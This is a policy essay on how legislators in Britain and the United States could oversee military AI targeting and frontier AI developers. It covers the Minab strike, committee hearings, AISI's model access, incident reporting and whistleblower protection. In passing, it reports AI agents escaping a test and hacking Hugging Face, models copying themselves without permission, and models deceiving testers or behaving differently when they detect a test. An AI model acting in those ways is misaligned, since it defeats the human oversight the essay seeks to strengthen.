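A strike at the start of the war in February 2026 killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), an algorithm reportedly identified the target, the data was allegedly out of date and human checks failed to catch the mistake. A United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

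Members of Congress need to know what went wrong, because each possible cause has a different remedy. If an old database listed the school as a military building, the software may have worked as its designers intended, and someone should have updated the database. If the data was current and the model misread it, the Pentagon needs better testing. If an officer had a warning on the screen and approved the strike anyway, the problem lies in training or in the pace of the work. Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of roughly one every 86 seconds. Different teams would have worked on targets at the same time, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

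The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, rather than the armed services or intelligence committees, held the hearing on military AI and civilian harm more than six months later, on 16 September. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the hosts as its co-chairs, James McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican. The commission is a bipartisan House body that holds hearings on human rights but cannot act on bills, and the Pentagon is not required to send it regular reports.

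McGovern and Smith asked broadly whether existing law and safeguards are enough as armed forces adopt AI. Their five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing put this serious concern on record, but no serving official was among the listed witnesses, so nobody there could say what had happened at Minab.

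*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the strike by 26 November. Earlier that month, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what members should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Ruben Gallego's letter in June was about weapons policy, not the strike.

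Some members may have learned much more in closed briefings, but the public and most of Congress cannot tell whether they did. The president's party controls the committees that have the power to demand the investigation's papers. In this case so far, the American system seems to give a few people a right to know without obliging anyone to use it. If it becomes law, the Senate's draft repository of AI incidents would help only with later cases.

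### What cleared members would need to see

Members with access to classified information could ask for four kinds of record, all of which a competent programme office should already have, instead of a general briefing on "responsible AI". Such a briefing would not have helped anyone prevent the strike on the school.

- Test results, with the conditions of each test. A single accuracy figure hides too much. A system that is right 99% of the time over 10,000 buildings still makes 100 mistakes, and all of them could be buildings that have changed their use, such as a barracks that became a school. Members should see results for each type of target, the age of the data, and how closely the tests resembled the places where the military now operates.

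- Error and override rates. The error rate is how often the software is wrong, and the override rate is how often people reject its advice. Members need both, because a low override rate can mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

- Changes of use. The record would show when a tool approved for one job, such as sorting satellite images, began to do another, such as ranking targets. It would also list software updates and say which tests the military repeated after each one.

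- Incidents, including those that harmed nobody. For each, members should be able to see what the system recommended, what the operator saw and did, and what the military changed afterwards.

An override rate alone does not show how many of a system's mistakes officers miss. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets in a month and officers reject 20, an override rate of 2%. Investigators later find that ten of the rejected recommendations were mistakes and ten were sound. Testers run an exercise in which they plant known errors among the recommendations, and the officers catch one in five. If the officers did equally well in the field, the ten mistakes they caught were a fifth of the total, so the system made about 50 and officers approved about 40 of them. A department could truthfully tell committee members that officers rejected bad recommendations every month without mentioning the mistakes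 they approved.

The estimate is rough, since tired people in a war may do worse than they did in an exercise. Members would still learn far more from it than from an assurance that a human makes the final decision. A committee can request these figures without a large staff, but it would need at least one or two cleared specialists to spot a test that was too easy. Rockefeller wrote in his letter that he could not fully evaluate the surveillance program because he was unable to consult staff.

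The Senate Intelligence Committee has shown that records are more useful for oversight than briefings. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA documents on the interrogation of prisoners after the attacks of September 2001. In the summary it published in December 2014, the committee concluded that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. A year later Congress passed stricter limits on interrogation. But the study took more than five years, and the committee had a long fight with the CIA and the White House to publish even part of it.

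British committee members would also face the problem that some of the secrets would belong to other countries. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, as Cole and Wilkinson describe. Governments usually share such material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. A minister could refuse a committee's request by saying that an ally objected, and members would have no way to check.

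### The cost of not being able to speak

Committee members who see secret information cannot use it in public. In May 2011 Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned colleagues that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a counter-terrorism law. He could not tell them what the interpretation was. Little happened until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The documents bore out Wyden's warning, and Congress restricted the practice in 2015.

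A briefing can also protect the department from later criticism. Once officials have told the committee about a system, they can say that Congress knew, and members cannot publicly explain what they were told or how little of it they understood. Some legislators avoid classified briefings for this reason, although doing so does not improve their chances of finding a fault in the system.

Secrecy weakens American committees less than British ones, because American committees can cut a programme's funding in a classified annex, and officials will feel the cut even if the newspapers never learn of it. British committees depend much more on publicity. The proposed nuclear committee would have no control over funding and no way to publicise its findings, so it would rely entirely on the prime minister and defence secretary wanting to hear bad news. The Intelligence and Security Committee's arrangement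 is better for AI in weapons, because its members can at least publish a report with gaps in it and say that the gaps matter.

Governments could also publish much of the information on the list without helping an enemy. Since 2014 the US intelligence agencies have published yearly statistics on their use of some surveillance powers, without naming targets. Defence ministries could likewise publish the number of AI incidents, the share of systems retested after an update, and the number of times a tool was put to a new use. Error rates for a particular weapon would have to stay secret, since an enemy could exploit them. But a committee could still tell the public that it had asked for those rates and that the minister had refused, as the ISC did with the advice on the 2015 drone strike.

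## Overseeing frontier AI companies

The government often doesn't have the facts a committee needs to oversee frontier AI. A defence minister can find out how often a weapon's software makes mistakes, even if they refuse to tell the committee. With frontier AI, the companies know what a model did in testing, how it behaves without its safeguards and how much their own staff already rely on it. British officials can examine a model before release only if the company agrees.

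*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and attracting top researchers despite paying less than the companies do. But it describes AISI's access as under threat.

In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by press reports that AISI could not get some models for testing before release, according to Computer Weekly. Developers had agreed to such tests at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack powers. Britain has had two new prime ministers since then, but AISI still needs developers' agreement to test their models.

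A committee that wants to know whether a model is safe gets its answer third-hand. The company decides what to show AISI, AISI decides what to tell ministers, and ministers decide what to tell members. Ministers may therefore be telling the truth when they say they don't know.

### Three panels in one afternoon

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee tried to take a more direct route by calling the companies, their former employees and the state's testers to give evidence on the same day. It had already sought answers from ministers. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), a transcript from before the committee changed its name, records Kanishka Narayan and two colleagues giving evidence on 8 July. In September the chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, wrote to him asking about the government's approach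 to regulation. Narayan replied with a copy of an article he had written for the Times.

On 22 September, three weeks before the hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its invitations to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with sample questions. According to *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), members might ask whether the law should require safety testing before release, and whether companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, such as a model deceiving people or copying itself without permission. A company that expects such questions has to settle on answers, and its lobbyists and safety researchers may not have agreed on any before.

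The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels for 13 October. Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, appeared on the first with the researcher Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI. Kokotajlo told members that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high", according to Koopman's *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (2026). He also said he had felt pressure to "mince" his words "a bit" in public, and that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous.

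Both men left in 2024, and Adler acknowledged that the culture might have changed since. Their evidence was about how one company had treated unwelcome findings two years earlier, so members could learn little from it about the models that worried them in October 2026. But members now had specific allegations to raise with the companies' representatives, who were due to appear before them within the hour.

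Those representatives were mostly policy staff. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, who sits in the House of Lords and was once Rishi Sunak's chief of staff. OpenAI sent his counterpart, Meta its vice-president for global policy, and Google DeepMind a senior director. People in these jobs can say which rules their employer would accept, but they are less likely to know what happened in a particular test. A committee investigating a test would do better to ask for the person who ran it.

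The last panel consisted of AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and two senior civil servants. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". Three weeks earlier, Narayan had written that he was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. The two statements are compatible, but the officials' admission makes it much clearer that the government had not settled on a plan.

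The committee also decided to keep the inquiry open after each report and track recommendations and commitments, which the Lords committee on AI in weapons could not do.

### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

Members agreed their report on 10 November and published it eight days later. The Defence Committee's AI inquiry had taken about a year. The business committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, so criticism of the government needed Labour votes.

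*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that safety rules would help the economy. The committee cites estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, but argues that this will happen only if people trust AI enough to use it. This is a shrewd way to address a government that wants growth, but it is the weakest part of the case, because people use many products they distrust, such as social media. The stronger point is that AISI is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's.

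The committee named ten things missing from Britain's arrangements. The right-hand column gives an example of what each absence can mean.

| What Britain lacks, according to the committee | What that can mean |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | No official line on how much help with, say, a pathogen is too much |
| Statutory powers of access to models | AISI tests what companies lend it |
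| Independent verification of safety claims | Nobody can repeat a company's tests without its consent |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Staff can use a model for months before anyone outside knows of it |
| Safety evidence before release | A developer need not show its case to anyone |
| Mandatory incident reporting | A company can decide whether to disclose an escape |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Ministers can ask a company to wait |
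| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public |
| Liability and redress | An injured person may not know whom to sue |
| Protection for whistleblowers | An employee who speaks out may lose a job and shares |

Most other oversight powers depend on model access, since an official who has not seen a model cannot verify a claim about it or decide to stop it. A law would have to define access, because a tester who can only type questions into the finished product learns much less than one who can switch off the safeguards and run the model for several weeks.

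The best objection to a legal duty is that it could spoil the working relationship between companies and AISI. Companies lend AISI their models partly because it finds flaws they missed, and if compelled they might hand over the minimum and deal with AISI through lawyers. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* proposes enforcing only companies' existing promises to identify and manage risks, test before deployment and be open with the government about how they have done so. Giving AISI a power to use only when a company refused to cooperate would probably also keep most of the goodwill.

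Access before release may also come too late. AISI told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". A model used this way matters long before its release, which is why the committee listed internal use as a separate gap.

One of Chi Onwurah's unanswered questions in September was about incident reporting. Several companies, and AISI itself, have disclosed incidents voluntarily, but these disclosures don't show how many others they withheld. A company that reports honestly also looks worse than a rival that says nothing. A legal duty to report would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies that obey it.

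A power to stop a model would be the hardest to use. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, as the committee acknowledged. Britain could forbid a company to sell a model to British customers, but it could not stop the company from training one in California. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical settings needed to run it, a sales ban achieves little.

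The power to block a model also depends on first publishing a threshold and testing products already on sale. If AISI found that a new model gave dangerous help with a cyberattack in three attempts out of a hundred, a minister who blocked it without a published threshold would have to persuade a judge that three was too many. The company would point to an older product, still on sale, that nobody had tested.

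**Whistleblowers** who had left the companies supplied much of what the committee learned in October about conduct inside them. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, risking shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Current employees have fresher knowledge but more to lose, and they usually stay away from hearings.

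### A law now, or principles first

Another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already asked for legislation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after 14 months, ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The committee draws its 12 members equally from the two Houses and lists six of them as Labour, so the governing party had no majority.

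The human rights committee focused mainly on harm that AI already causes. It heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flags workers for disciplinary action without good cause, and recognises faces in public places. It also found that large developers can pass liability on to the users of their systems. A council that buys a biased tool may then be liable for a bias that only the developer could have detected.

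The committee wanted a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its 20 recommendations included a duty on developers to look for risks and a ban on software that claims to infer people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*).

Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, was also campaigning for the more drastic step of banning superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually everything. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the proposed ban. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

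A reluctant minister can use the differences between the two committees' plans. The human rights committee wants one law with one regulator. The business committee thinks no single approach is enough and lists five: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Some Conservatives want neither plan. Lord Harper, a former minister, told the Lords in June that existing regulators should apply shared principles and that he did not support a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

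On 30 November, at the Commons Liaison Committee, where committee chairs question the prime minister, Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction, and said he wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). Under the plan in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

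In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) wrote that the business committee's report had "set out many of the principles the PM picked up". Both sets of principles include disclosure of incidents and independent checks. The government had moved far from its position in February, when Narayan's main message was that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

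But the committee is unlikely to have caused much of this. Burnham arrived with an announcement ready and read members part of AISI's letter, which he had received the day before. Byrne mentioned in his question that the prime minister had already promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency, and Byrne had talked in October of using that presidency to set global standards. So the committee was partly following the government's plan. The summer's escapes and a month of argument about AI building AI would have pushed any prime minister in the same direction. Comparing drafts of the compact from before and after 18 November, if they exist, would show whether officials took anything from the report.

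The committees got an admission in October that ministers had made no decision, and in November they got the prime minister to state on record the order in which he would act. They have not obtained a right for AISI to access models, a duty to report incidents or a power to stop a release. A compact between governments creates none of these in British law unless Parliament legislates. The government's reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due by 18 January 2027, and its answers on access and reporting will show more about its plans than Burnham's remarks did.

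### The American testing framework

In the United States, the executive branch has gained more access to AI models, but Congress has gained hardly any more information. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them to return on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

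The American government therefore stretched a law meant for something else to exercise the stopping power that the British committee wants. Congress had set no test for when to use that power and had not required the government to explain its use afterwards. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

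No committee had gotten the details released by then. The questions members published in August and September were addressed to the companies and were about the summer's escapes. The president's party controls the committees that could subpoena the framework.

Congress has two options that look better than sending more letters. It could write a reporting requirement into the defence bill, as it did for changes to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. And because Commerce acted against Anthropic under export-control law, the House Foreign Affairs Committee may be able to demand some of the records, as it did with the licences for Nvidia's H200 chips. This second option would cover the forced withdrawal better than the voluntary tests.

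Committees in countries without a leading developer have less access to frontier AI companies. Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, for example, deals with companies whose headquarters and test records are mostly abroad.

### A cleared committee that sees test results

The most ambitious way for legislators to get closer to the facts would be for AISI to send its results to a small group of members allowed to see secrets, under an Act like the one that governs the Intelligence and Security Committee. For each model, AISI would tell them when it got access, what the company let it do, which weaknesses it found and what the company changed before release. Members would question AISI and the companies in private and publish yearly totals.

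Suppose AISI examined ten models in a year. It received eight before release and found serious weaknesses in five of those, and the companies fixed the weaknesses in four. The committee could publish these numbers without naming a company or describing a flaw. The public would learn that one model had gone on sale with a serious weakness the government knew about, and that two had arrived too late for testing to affect their release.

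The design fails if AISI's access to models stays voluntary, because a company that disliked the committee could stop sharing its models. Committee members also could not warn anyone about a bad result before a model's release. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so testers would need to tell members how confident they are in the results.

The idea extends Ashley Deeks's proposal that the executive notify Congress of high-risk uses of AI in national security. The business committee's summary does not recommend this, although the committee wants a government "accountable to Parliament" to decide what risk is acceptable. Companies would object that test results contain commercial secrets, a fair concern that already applies to AISI's staff. Ministers may prefer a body like their planned nuclear committee, which would report to them privately, in which case the yearly totals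 might never be published.

### A duty to report incidents to the legislature

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027 the office must send the legislature an anonymised summary every year. Reports go to an agency first because a committee has no staff on duty overnight and no means of containing an escaped AI agent.

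Much depends on how the law defines a reportable incident. California's definition covers loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test and hacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company could argue that such an escape fell outside the law. A broader definition would catch near misses, which are often the most informative incidents, but it would also produce so many trivial reports that a committee would stop reading them.

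A British version could define two classes of incident. AISI would report serious incidents to a committee within weeks, while members would see only a yearly count of near misses at each company. The British version would also have to cover AISI, which had incidents of its own this year and cannot be the only judge of whether they were worth reporting.

The business committee wants mandatory reporting, and Burnham's compact would include disclosure of incidents between countries. The government has not committed to a domestic reporting duty. Byrne described the companies at the October hearing as in "disarray" over the rules needed, which suggests that not all of them would resist. While it is open to amendment, a cyber security bill may be a quicker route than a new AI law. Howse (2026), in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, reported in July that parliamentarians saw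 an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill.

### A technical office for members

Parliament already provides its members with some expertise. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing published the day before the October hearing, explains the main risks and how governments handle them. It is a good introduction for members new to the subject, but it is not designed to verify a particular company's claims.

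Committees would send questions to a technical office, whose staff would read the companies' published test reports, talk to outside researchers and return a short assessment before the hearing. If a company planned to tell members that its model had passed a test for dangerous biological capabilities, the office could suggest asking how many attempts the testers made, whether the safeguards were on, and whether they tested the version on sale. If the company's policy director could not answer at the hearing, they would at least have to promise a written reply.

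Ten specialists might be enough for Westminster, but they would be hard to recruit because the office would compete for them with AISI and with companies that pay far more than either. Its staff would often come from those companies and might hope to return. The office could not test unreleased models without the access that AISI lacks, so its advice would rest largely on what companies publish.

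The Liaison Committee's idea of an Office of Public Evidence came close to this. Opponents of such offices usually cite cost and duplication, but duplication is partly the purpose here, because AISI works for ministers and a committee may want to know whether ministers have understood AISI's findings.

### Protected disclosure to committees

An employee who knows about a hidden test result could tell a committee. In Britain, an Act of 1892 makes it a crime to punish someone for evidence they give to a committee of either House of Parliament. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to the right recipient, and cancels contract terms that would prevent them. MPs have been on the official list of recipients since 2014, but only for subjects that the law already assigns to another listed body, usually a regulator. Frontier AI has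 no regulator, so an employee worried that a model deceives its testers may find that the concern fits no subject on the list.

Parliament could close that gap with a short amendment that made frontier AI safety a listed subject and named a committee as a recipient, with a secure channel for disclosures. Employees could then send the committee documents or testimony, and members could hear them in private if necessary. This would mainly help members ask better questions. A chair who knows that a company shelved an internal forecast can ask for it by title without revealing who mentioned it.

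The amendment would not protect most of the people with the relevant knowledge, because they work in California and a British statute cannot stop an American employer from dismissing them. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to protect employees of AI companies who report dangers, including to Congress. That bill would help British committees more than any law Westminster could pass.

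Anonymity is also hard to protect when only six people attended the meeting. A committee without technical staff may struggle to tell a serious warning from an office quarrel, or may publish a detail that helps someone get around a safeguard. Companies cite the risk of publishing such details when they defend confidentiality agreements. In an open letter of June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, accepted that trade secrets deserve protection but asked for a way to raise concerns with regulators and qualified outsiders without having to go to the press.
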